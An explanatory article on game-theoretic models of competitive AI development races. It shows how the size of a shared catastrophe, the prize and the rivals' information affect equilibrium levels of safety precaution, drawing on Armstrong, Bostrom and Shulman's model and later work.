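# The size of a shared catastrophe, the prize for winning, and safe equilibria in models of AI races

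## The prize, the shared loss and the kinds of equilibrium

In an AI race, companies or states compete to be the first to build a very powerful artificial intelligence. The target is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most human cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. The winner may gain a large commercial or military advantage. But hurrying raises the chance of a catastrophe, such as the loss of human control over the new system, that would harm the losers as well as the winner.

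Researchers study such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) published an early model in *Racing to the Precipice*, and others have followed. The subject took on practical importance in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that leaders of rival companies voiced support and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on the subject. Fudenberg and Koh also identify the obstacle: a firm may see no point in holding back when it expects its competitors to carry on at full speed. How bad would the catastrophe have to be before that reasoning fails?

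### Four outcomes

Take two developers, A and B. For A, the race can end in four ways:

- Nobody builds the technology. A gets 0, the point from which A measures everything else.
- A wins and there is no catastrophe. A gets the prize, V.
- B wins and there is no catastrophe. A gets L, the value of a rival's safe victory.
- There is a catastrophe. A gets −D, whoever caused it. D is the shared loss.

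L can be positive or negative. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, make it positive because the country that comes second can still adopt what the winner built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a fear common among advocates of racing, that an authoritarian rival would use its lead to dominate the world permanently. A government that expects this would set L far below zero. It may even set L below −D, which means it would prefer a catastrophe to the rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues mention this case but set it aside.

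In some models, someone always builds AI. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, and Armstrong and colleagues assume that some team always finishes. Restraint in these models therefore means building carefully. If two developers both show restraint, each has a fair chance of receiving V and otherwise receives L.

### Why precaution costs speed

Precaution is any effort or delay that lowers both the chance of catastrophe and the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues use a simple model of this trade-off. Each team has a capability and picks a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.8 and precaution 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a weaker team with capability 0.6 and precaution 0.2, which scores 0.4. The winner's precaution is also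 the probability that its AI works safely, so in this case the chance of disaster is 80%.

Precaution can put a competitor at a disadvantage in other ways. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider capability checks and staged releases, which slow progress, and describe safety as a tax on capability. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks, so precaution mainly means waiting. In Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, tighter restrictions make the technology safer but weaker in the contest that follows.

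The models also differ in whose carelessness affects the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precaution matters, while in Polborn's the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone, whether or not it wins. This difference determines whether a developer facing a reckless rival is pivotal, meaning that it can still lower the chance of catastrophe by holding back.

### Best responses and equilibria

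Suppose that each developer has just two choices: restraint, which here means building nothing, and racing. Let V be 100, L be −60 and D be 500. A developer that races alone always wins, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. If both race, each is equally likely to win and the chance of catastrophe rises to 15%. (All these numbers are invented for illustration.)

The expected payoff of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A developer that races alone gets 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. The developer that holds back gets 0.9 × (−60) − 0.1 × 500 = −104. If both race, each gets 20 on average from a safe finish, halfway between 100 and −60, so the expected payoff for each is 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 500 = −58. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

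| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −104, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, −104 | −58, −58 |

A developer's best response is the choice that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what the other does. Racing is A's best response if B restrains, because it yields 40 rather than 0, and also if B races, because it yields −58 rather than −104. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning that it is best whatever B does, and the same is true for B.

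A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither developer can gain by changing its own choice alone. Here the only equilibrium is for both to race. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and in this case both developers would prefer 0 to −58. An equilibrium is reckless if everyone races at full speed or takes the least precaution available, and safe if everyone refrains from racing or takes full precaution.

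In many models, developers can choose any level of precaution within a range. The best level is often somewhere in the middle, where the benefit of slightly more safety would equal the harm from a slightly lower chance of winning. But sometimes one effect outweighs the other across the whole range, so the developer chooses either the minimum or the maximum, which economists call a corner solution. Armstrong and colleagues find that the only equilibrium is no precaution when capability hardly affects who wins and skimping on safety decides the race, but that every team takes full precaution when capability matters enough.

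### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and harmony

Game theorists classify two-choice games by the order of four payoffs, labelled T, R, P and S. T (temptation) is the payoff from racing while the rival restrains, R (reward) is the payoff from mutual restraint, P (punishment) is the payoff from mutual racing, and S (the sucker's payoff) is the payoff from restraining while the rival races. In the example above, raising D alone produces four different games.

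| D | T | R | P | S | Order | Game | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85 | 0 | 9.5 | −59 | T > P > R > S | Deadlock | Mutual racing |
| 500 | 40 | 0 | −58 | −104 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma | Mutual racing |
| 1,000 | −10 | 0 | −133 | −154 | R > T > P > S | Stag hunt | Mutual racing or mutual restraint |
| 2,000 | −110 | 0 | −283 | −254 | R > T > S > P | Harmony | Mutual restraint |

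In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is strictly dominant, yet both sides end up worse off than if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this game to underlie most arguments for racing. They assign payoffs of 4 for racing alone (T), 3 for mutual restraint (R), 2 for mutual racing (P) and 0 for holding back alone (S), then revise two of them. They first lower P from 2 to 1 to account for the dangers of a race. This makes mutual racing worse, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because the payoffs keep the same order (4 > 3 > 1 > 0). They then lower T from 4 to 3 because the winner might not dominate everyone else. Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint, so racing is no longer strictly dominant.

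In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the shared stag, but a hunter who waits for it alone goes hungry. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this game a trust dilemma and argue that it fits a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. They argue that the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power at home are so great that each state would rather hold back if the other does. On this view, a state races only because it doubts that its rival will hold back. The required trust is how confident a state must be in its rival's restraint before restraint is its own best choice, and it depends on the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues call the same structure a coordination game.

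Harmony requires R > T and S > P. Restraint is then dominant, and trust no longer matters, because a developer holds back even when its rival is certain to race. Roussel and colleagues call a world of this kind Safe Harmony. They call the world in which only racing is stable Preemption, and point out that it includes the prisoner's dilemma but is not identical to it.

In a deadlock, racing is dominant, as it is in a prisoner's dilemma, but both developers prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so neither has reason to regret the outcome. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a race in which each round, taken alone, is a deadlock. A developer gets 2.4 for racing alone (T), 2 when both race (P), 1 when both hold back (R) and 0.6 for holding back alone (S). The race becomes a dilemma only when the risk from unsafe play accumulates over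 the rounds, and mutual safety gives the higher total payoff once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%.

The game of chicken also arises occasionally. If mutual racing raised the chance of catastrophe to 20% instead of 15%, a D of 800 would give T = 10, R = 0, S = −134 and P = −144. Each developer would then prefer to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races. In the stable outcomes, one developer races and the other holds back.

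### Why a catastrophe can have a payoff of zero

Payoffs have no natural unit or zero. Adding the same amount to all of a developer's payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change its decisions. If every payoff u becomes a + bu, with b above zero, each expected payoff E becomes a + bE, so whichever option had the higher expected payoff still does. Such a change preserves the ratio of one payoff difference to another, for example (V − L)/(V + D), the gap between winning and losing as a share of the gap between winning and catastrophe.

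Authors use this freedom to pick a scale that makes their algebra easy, so the same race can look quite different from one model to another. Here is the race with V = 100, L = −60 and D = 500 on the scales of three models.

| Scale | Safe victory | Rival's safe victory | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 100 | −60 | −500 |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Polborn | 0.36 | 0 | −1 |
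| Roussel and colleagues, if the winner takes all | 1 | 0 | −2.75 |

In every row, the gap between winning and losing is about 27% of the gap between winning and catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues call this share enmity. On their scale, a larger shared loss means lower enmity, so doubling D from 500 to 1,000 reduces it from 0.27 to 0.15. Disaster's value of 0 marks the bottom of the scale and doesn't mean that disaster is harmless. If their model included an outcome in which nobody builds, its value would be 0.83.

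Other zeros are assumptions about the world. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster ends both firms' future profits and costs them nothing else. This fixes the size of D, and rescaling cannot undo it. They acknowledge this and add that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also bore some of the loss to society.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to put little weight on anything but the order of the numbers in their tables. This is fair for naming a game, since the order of the four expected payoffs determines which outcomes are stable. But those payoffs are averages over victory, defeat and catastrophe, so working out their order requires some view of how V, L and D compare.

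### The size of the loss and its probability

D is the severity of a catastrophe, which is separate from its likelihood. Precaution reduces only the likelihood. A 10% chance of losing 500 and a 1% chance of losing 5,000 both have an expected loss of 50, but the second gives a developer much more reason to be careful. A catastrophe would take away the prize V as well as cause the loss D, so for a developer certain to win, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (V + D). If V is 100, that is 6 in the first case and 51 in the second.

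Roussel and colleagues treat the chance of a catastrophe and its size separately. They set the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. That estimate does not determine the size of the loss, D, which they vary and measure in units of a safe victory. Abraham and colleagues use a single shared cost, which both countries bear if either one accelerates, so a higher cost in their model can represent a worse catastrophe or a more likely one.

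In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) describes a widely held intuition that a larger D makes racers careful, at least beyond some threshold. Tan argues that this intuition fails when everyone bears the loss, because the loss cancels out of the decision. The intuition seems to hold in the example, where mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once D passes 900, nine times the prize, and the only equilibrium once D passes 1,420.

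But the second threshold exists only if two racers are more dangerous than one. If the chance of catastrophe is instead 10% whether one developer races or both do, then against a racing rival A gets 18 − 0.1D from racing and −54 − 0.1D from restraint. Racing is better by 72 whatever the value of D, so mutual racing is stable however large the loss. A loss above 900 still makes mutual restraint stable as well.

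## Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race: how precaution varies with the stakes

Armstrong and colleagues described their race model in a 2013 technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Many later models extend or depart from it. Each team can choose any level of precaution, so the model can show precaution rising or falling gradually as the stakes change. But it represents the stakes with a single number, enmity.

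Each of the n teams in the race draws a capability, c, uniformly at random from between 0 and μ. As in the earlier example, a team's score is c − s, where s is its precaution. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, while a rival's safe victory is as bad as a catastrophe if e is 1.

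μ determines whether ability or corner-cutting decides the race. A team that goes from full precaution to none adds 1 to its score. If μ is 0.5, that is twice the gap between the best and worst possible teams, so the worst team can beat the best by taking no precautions when the best takes full precaution. If μ is 5, the more capable team will usually win whatever the other does.

### How much precaution each team takes

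In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think AI research is close to this case, since organisations know their resources but not how hard the problem is or which route leads to a solution. Every team then faces the same decision, so it is natural to look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which all teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

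Suppose one team reduces its precaution by a tiny amount, ε (epsilon). This has two effects:

- **It wins slightly more often.** The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have come second by less than ε. The top two scores are that close with probability of about nε/μ, and the team is the runner-up in one out of n of those cases, so its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. When it wins, it gets an AI worth s on average instead of a rival's AI worth s(1 − e), which is a gain of se. The expected gain is ε × se/μ.
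- **Its own victories become more dangerous.** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now less likely to be safe by ε. The expected cost is ε × 1/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en).

Precaution cannot exceed 1, so teams take full precaution whenever μ is at least en. Otherwise the chance of catastrophe is 1 − μ/(en).

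Each set of stakes has only one symmetric equilibrium. The gain from cutting corners grows with the shared level of precaution, because winning is worth more when the winner's AI is likely to be safe. The loss from cutting corners is 1/n whatever the level of precaution, so the gain and loss can be equal at only one level.

### From enmity to the size of the shared loss

To bring in the payoffs V, L and −D, add D to each of them and divide by V + D. A safe victory becomes 1, a catastrophe becomes 0, and a rival's safe victory becomes (L + D)/(V + D). This last value is 1 − e, so

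e = (V − L)/(V + D).

Substituting this into the equilibrium gives

s = μ(V + D)/(n(V − L)).

Precaution rises in a straight line as D grows, until it reaches 1. Full precaution requires

D ≥ n(V − L)/μ − V.

For two teams with V = 1, L = −1 and μ = 0.5, precaution is (1 + D)/8, and the threshold is D = 7.

| D | Enmity | Precaution | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
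| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | −1.5 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 25% | −1.25 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

A catastrophe seven times as large as the prize is enough to make both teams fully careful, while one three times as large leaves a 50% risk. The teams are worst off when D is about 3.5, because up to that point a larger loss hurts them more than their extra caution helps, and beyond it the risk falls fast enough to make up for the larger loss.

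In this model, careful development becomes the only symmetric equilibrium at the same value of D at which it first becomes an equilibrium. Unlike a stag hunt, the model has no range in which both full precaution and recklessness are stable, so teams with enough reason to be careful reach the safe outcome without needing to trust each other.

The harm of losing to a rival affects the threshold more than the prize does. In the example, the threshold for D is 3V − 4L, so raising the prize by 1 raises the required D by 3, while making a rival's victory worse by 1 raises it by 4. If the prize rose from 1 to 100, full precaution would require a D of 304. The prize has less effect because a catastrophe would destroy it too, so a larger prize gives a team more reason to be careful as well as more reason to hurry. Even an enormous prize cannot eliminate precaution here, because as V grows, enmity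 approaches 1 and precaution falls towards μ/n, which is 0.25. Enmity can exceed 1 only if a team prefers a catastrophe to a rival's victory, a case that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine.

Doubling μ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the threshold from 7 to 3. If μ is at least n, teams take full precaution at every enmity up to 1, and the size of the catastrophe makes no difference.

The formula also shows that Armstrong and colleagues' model allows the cost of a catastrophe, D, to exceed the value of winning, V. If a safe defeat is worth 0, D is larger than V whenever enmity is below 0.5. People commonly miss this because the model's scale makes it hard to see. Roussel and colleagues, for example, list the possibility that D exceeds V as a difference between their own model and the older one.

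Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. These measures narrow the gap between winning and losing, V − L. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines another way to narrow it, a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away a share of any extremely large profits from AI. The winner then keeps less, and the losers get some benefit from the donations.

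If the teams pledge half the prize to causes they rate at 0.6, on the scale where their own safe victory is 1 and catastrophe is 0, Bova and colleagues' formula multiplies enmity by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. In the example with D = 3, this would cut the risk from 50% to 20%. The pledge leaves the winner with less, but Bova and colleagues find that firms would often gain from signing, especially when the race is dangerous, provided the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs.

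### What the teams know

The threshold of 7 depends on the teams not knowing anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know everyone's capability, and for teams that know only their own.

If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of precaution depends on its advantage over the runner-up, Δ (delta). To overtake a leader with precaution s, the runner-up must lower its own precaution below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be at most s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking therefore isn't worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets its precaution at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ is larger than e.

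A team that leads by Δ takes full precaution once the shared loss D reaches (V − L)/Δ − V. With the payoffs above, a lead of 0.25 requires a D of 7, a lead of 0.1 requires 19 and a lead of 0.05 requires 39. Even a huge shared loss may not lead to full precaution when the top two teams are almost level.

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses precaution x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risks because they would rarely win by being careful. With V = 1, L = −1 and μ = 0.5, averaging over all the capabilities two teams might draw gives the following chances of catastrophe.

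| D | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 7 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 19 | 0% | 70% | 19% |
| 99 | 0% | 67% | 4% |

When teams know only their own capability, the risk never falls below two-thirds, however large D becomes. Teams facing an almost unlimited loss should care about little except avoiding it, but a team's precaution reduces the risk only if that team wins. As D grows, the teams' scores bunch closely together, and a team that took noticeably more care would lose to weaker rivals it now beats. Those rivals take less precaution than it does, so its extra care would let a more dangerous team win.

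Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the race is safest when no team knows anything about capabilities. But in their model, even the smallest lead in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use a model with chance, where a higher score improves the odds of winning by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. Ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. When luck matters more, a leader gains less from reducing its precaution to stay ahead of a close rival, and both become much more careful.

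Luck also lowers the loss needed for full precaution. If luck halved the extra chance of winning that a team gets from cutting corners, the threshold in the no-information example would fall from 7 to 3. The required loss is therefore hard to estimate in practice, since it depends on how predictable research is as well as on how bad a catastrophe would be.

### Whose precaution counts

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precaution because a careless team that produces a disastrous AI before anyone else finishes has won the race. This is reasonable if the first powerful AI ends the competition. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption but call it a limitation, because a state that loses the race might go on to build its own superintelligence.

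Emery-Xu and colleagues let the safety of the technology depend on the loser's precaution as well as the winner's, as it might if both sides run dangerous tests during the race. In the no-information race, this reduces precaution, because some of the benefit of a team's precaution now comes when its rival wins, and the team values that outcome less than its own victory. If winner and loser contribute equally, the risk in the example with D = 3 rises from 50% to 62.5%, and the threshold for full precaution rises from 7 to 8.

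That is a modest change, but other ways of sharing responsibility have larger effects. In Polborn's model, the least careful developer determines the risk, so no team can reduce the danger alone. It is therefore always an equilibrium for every team to be reckless.

The same assumption determines whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous. They do in Armstrong and colleagues' no-information case. A team gains as much from skimping on safety however many teams compete, but the expected harm from doing so falls as teams are added, because a team's carelessness matters only if it wins, and it wins less often. The required D rises from 7 with two teams to 19 with five.

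Polborn finds the opposite. In Polborn's model, a developer that becomes the least careful bears the extra risk however many rivals it has, but being slightly bolder is less likely to win it the prize as more competitors join. When the prize is small compared with the loss, a race between two developers is the most reckless.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees with Armstrong and colleagues but explains the danger differently. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, and each lab contributes an equal share of the total hazard. As more labs join, each one's speed adds a smaller share, so each has less reason to slow down. In an illustrative calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the increase comes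 entirely from their incentives. If each new lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, labs may slow down as more join, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

These results make it hard to say in general how much larger D must be in a crowded race, because that depends on whether a developer's carelessness can hurt it even when another developer wins.

### One choice, and no way to stop

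Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' race chooses its level of precaution once, so no team can reward a rival for being careful or respond to one that slows down. The paper describes a process that might lead to the equilibrium, in which each team trims its precautions a little, sees the others do the same and trims again, but its calculation doesn't use this process.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out observation and coordination over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance a technology and can stop for good at any moment. If they see each other's decisions immediately, a firm that stops at a sufficiently dangerous point knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Information about decisions therefore makes restraint easier. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, public information about capabilities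 makes restraint harder, because a team that knows a rival is close behind may cut corners.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, some team always builds the AI, so teams can choose only how carefully to proceed. In the example, with D = 3, each team expects −1.5 from the race but would get 0 if neither built anything, so both would prefer to call it off.

Suppose that a team could publicly withdraw before the others chose their precaution. If one of the two teams withdrew, the other could take full precaution and still win. The team that withdrew would get L, which is −1, instead of the −1.5 it expects from racing, so a team certain that its rival would stay in would rather drop out. But if the rival dropped out first, the team would prefer to stay and collect the prize of 1. The race would become a game of chicken, and it could end safely with a single developer even at a D of 3, which is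 less than half the threshold for full precaution.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar gap between what firms do and what they would like to happen. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the number of firms passes a critical level, the firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them.

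### Risk that remains after full precaution

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, full precaution makes a catastrophe impossible. Suppose instead that even an AI built with full precaution has a probability q of causing a catastrophe, so that an AI built with precaution s is safe with probability (1 − q)s. On the scale where a catastrophe is worth 0, this multiplies every expected payoff by 1 − q. The teams' choices and the D needed for full precaution therefore stay the same, but full precaution now leaves a risk of q.

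Gan's model illustrates how large that remaining risk might be. It covers the period in which AI advances from automating the engineering of machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three competing labs take 18 months to get through it, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. They would not go slower, because the losses from further delay would outweigh the benefit of the extra safety. Gan takes the 75% from a published scenario and presents the figures as illustrations, not estimates of the actual danger.

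If q were 6% in the two-team example, both teams would still take full precaution once D reached 7. Each team's expected payoff from the race would be −0.42 at D = 7 and −6 at D = 100. In both cases the teams would do better if nobody built the AI, and the gap widens as D grows.

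## When taking no precautions is an equilibrium

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can be very careless, but they almost always take some precautions. A winner that takes none is certain to cause a catastrophe, so if every team took none, each would get −D whoever won. A team that raised its precaution from 0 to 0.01 would win slightly less often, but this wouldn't make it worse off, because the victories it gave up would all have ended in disaster. It would be better off overall, because 1% of its remaining victories would be safe.

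The exception is a race in which μ is exactly 0, so all teams are equally capable. A team that takes any precaution is then certain to lose to a rival that takes none, and it gets −D like everyone else. Armstrong and colleagues say that zero precaution is the only equilibrium "around" μ = 0, but their formula, s = μ/(en), gives a little precaution for small positive values of μ. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 0.01, each team chooses s = 0.005 and the chance of catastrophe is 99.5%.

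These teams know that carelessness is fatal, but real developers may hope that it won't be. Polborn assumes that even a completely unrestrained technology might turn out to be safe, and gives the example of the first atomic bomb. Some of the physicists who built it feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but we now know that even much larger explosions do not.

### Adding a survival floor

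Suppose a winner that takes no precautions still avoids catastrophe with probability r, the survival floor. Each team now chooses a safety level s between r and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. Its score is still its capability minus s, so each percentage point of safety slows the team as much as before.

Within this range, a tiny cut in s has the same benefit and the same cost as in the original model. The only difference is that s cannot fall below r, which gives three cases:

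- **μ/(en) is below r.** Even at the floor, teams would gain by cutting further if they could, so they all take the least precaution available.
- **μ/(en) is between r and 1.** Teams take partial precautions and s = μ/(en).
- **μ/(en) is 1 or more.** Teams take full precaution.

Teams begin to take precautions when D passes rn(V − L)/μ − V. They take full precautions once D reaches n(V − L)/μ − V, as in the original model.

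With V = 1, L = −1, n = 2 and μ = 0.5, μ/(en) is (1 + D)/8. If r is 0.8, teams take no precautions when D is below 5.4, partial precautions when it is between 5.4 and 7, and full precautions when it is above 7. If r is 0.5, the lower cutoff falls to 3 and the upper one stays at 7. Roussel and colleagues assign a 15% risk to racing, which corresponds to a floor of r = 0.85 and would put the lower cutoff at 5.8. The table shows the chance of catastrophe, with an asterisk where teams take the least precaution available.

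| D | No floor | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50%* | 20%* |
| 3 | 50% | 50%* | 20%* |
| 5 | 25% | 25% | 20%* |
| 6 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each value of D still has only one symmetric equilibrium, so the teams' carelessness doesn't come from a lack of trust. When D is 3 and r is 0.8, each team expects a payoff of −0.6, though both would get 0 if both took full precaution. But a team that was sure its rival would take full precaution would still take less itself.

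The cutoffs depend heavily on how much of its score a team gives up for safety. In this version, removing the last 20% of risk lowers a team's score by only 0.2. If going from no precautions to full precaution still lowered it by a whole point, teams would take no precautions until D passed 31, and full precaution would require a D of 39.

### Can a large change pay?

The derivation covers only tiny changes in precaution. In an equilibrium, no team can gain from a large change either, and that condition holds here. For example, when D = 3 and r = 0.8, both teams are at the floor. If one team switched to full precaution, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 18% and its expected payoff from −0.6 to −0.97.

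Large cuts in precaution don't benefit a team either. If D is 7 and r is 0.5, both teams take full precaution and each has an expected payoff of 0. Either team could guarantee victory by dropping to the minimum level of precaution, but it would then face a 50% chance of catastrophe and an expected payoff of −3.

The more a team cuts its precautions, the fewer close rivals it has left to overtake and the more of its own victories it puts at risk of catastrophe. As a team adds precautions, it has fewer victories left to make safer, so the benefit shrinks relative to what the team gives up. The same calculation works for any number of teams.

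### Confidence in the technology

Teams that believe their technology is fairly safe take no precautions over a wider range of losses. Winning without precautions is worth more when it will probably end well, so each team has more reason to cut corners. In the example, when the floor rises from 0.5 to 0.8, teams take no precautions until D reaches 5.4 rather than 3.

If the teams are right about the floor, taking no precautions doesn't make the race more dangerous. In every row of the table, the risk with a floor of 0.8 is no higher than the risk with a floor of 0.5. But it can if they are wrong. Suppose D is 5 and the true floor is 0.5, but both teams believe it is 0.8. They take no precautions and run a 50% risk. If they had known the true floor, they would have chosen a safety level of 0.75 and run a 25% risk.

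Such mistakes are easy to make with a new technology. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would stop if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn calls that level of precision a fantasy, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists were using the right model. An early hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times as much energy as its designers had calculated, because they had misjudged one of the isotopes in the fuel.

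In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research, unlike a higher floor, favours slowing down over racing, since firms can move faster without outrunning what they know how to make safe. But when the danger rises in proportion to how far firms have outrun safety, racing at full speed remains a possible equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Developers may also respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks, which *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* calls risk compensation.

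### All-or-nothing choices

Carelessness can also be stable because developers have no moderate option. Suppose the two teams in the example, with a floor of 0.8, must choose between the floor and full precaution. Mutual carelessness is then an equilibrium up to a D of about 13.2, compared with 5.4 when they can choose any level. Mutual care becomes an equilibrium at a D of about 2.9 instead of 7. Between 2.9 and 13.2, both are equilibria, so the race is a stag hunt and the outcome depends on whether the teams trust each other.

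At D = 10, for example, a team facing a careless rival would benefit from raising its safety level from 0.8 to 0.85, but would be worse off raising it to 1 because it would win too rarely. With a floor of 0.5, a fully careful team could never beat a careless one, so mutual carelessness would be stable however large D was.

The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* analyses a game in which two sides each choose to build superintelligence or pause. In this game a second builder adds no risk, so it is an equilibrium for both sides to build however large D is, as in the earlier example of this kind.

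Mutual pausing is also an equilibrium once the chance of catastrophe reaches V/(V + D). If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% risk is enough. In a 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy, Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, described a similar incentive to race. A catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so they might as well take part and hope to win.

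This reasoning weakens if each careless developer adds a risk of its own. In an example from *Safety and performance with competing managers*, two developers each earn 1 if both act safely. Acting riskily triples a developer's payoff but creates an independent 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Both act riskily and expect 0.75 each. If the disaster instead gave each of them a loss of D, both acting riskily would stop being an equilibrium once D passed 1, because a developer that switched to safety would lower the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%.

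### Precautions that cost money

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, precaution costs only speed. Suppose that full precaution also costs each team K in money, that partial precaution costs proportionately less, and that teams pay whether or not they win. Without a survival floor, equilibrium precaution becomes

s = μ(V + D − nK)/(n(V − L)).

Teams now take no precautions until D passes nK − V. If K is 2 in the two-team example, they take none up to D = 3 and full precaution only from D = 11. This is because a team bears the cost whether or not it wins, while its extra safety helps only if it wins. But the cost has to be large to have this effect. If K is 1, the same as the prize, the range with no precautions ends at D = 1, where a rival's victory is already as bad as a catastrophe.

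Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study competitors that spend separately on safety and performance. They find that subsidising the more careful competitor to correct underspending on safety often helps if that competitor is much more concerned about safety than its rivals, but can often do harm if it is only somewhat more concerned.

*Safety and performance with competing managers* also includes a model in which developers spend separately on safety and performance, and any developer can cause a disaster for all. If one developer spends nothing on safety, disaster is certain, so its rival has no reason to spend anything on safety either. Both spending nothing on safety is therefore an equilibrium, however bad the disaster would be. But neither would have a reason to spend on performance, so this equilibrium looks more like giving up than racing.

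### Races that a small lead decides

Emery-Xu and colleagues use a number, m, to measure how decisive a race is. If m is 10, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 73% of the time. If m is 100, that team wins almost every time. When teams don't know their rivals' capabilities, a higher m always increases the risk, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, the risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one that luck almost entirely decides. In simulations, the risk rises sharply with m, then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

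In their model, teams take full precautions in equilibrium when luck largely decides the race. Taking no precautions is never an equilibrium as long as capabilities vary and luck plays some part. When teams know nothing about capabilities, they choose a precaution level of μ/(en) even in a perfectly decisive race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' version.

Precaution comes closest to zero when two teams know that they are exactly level. Each then chooses a precaution level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity (e) of 0.5, this is 0.4 when m is 10 and 0.04 when m is 100, and it approaches zero only as m grows without bound. But with a survival floor of 0.8, level teams would take the least precaution available once m passed 5. When m is 5, a team with a lead of 0.1 has only a 62% chance of winning.

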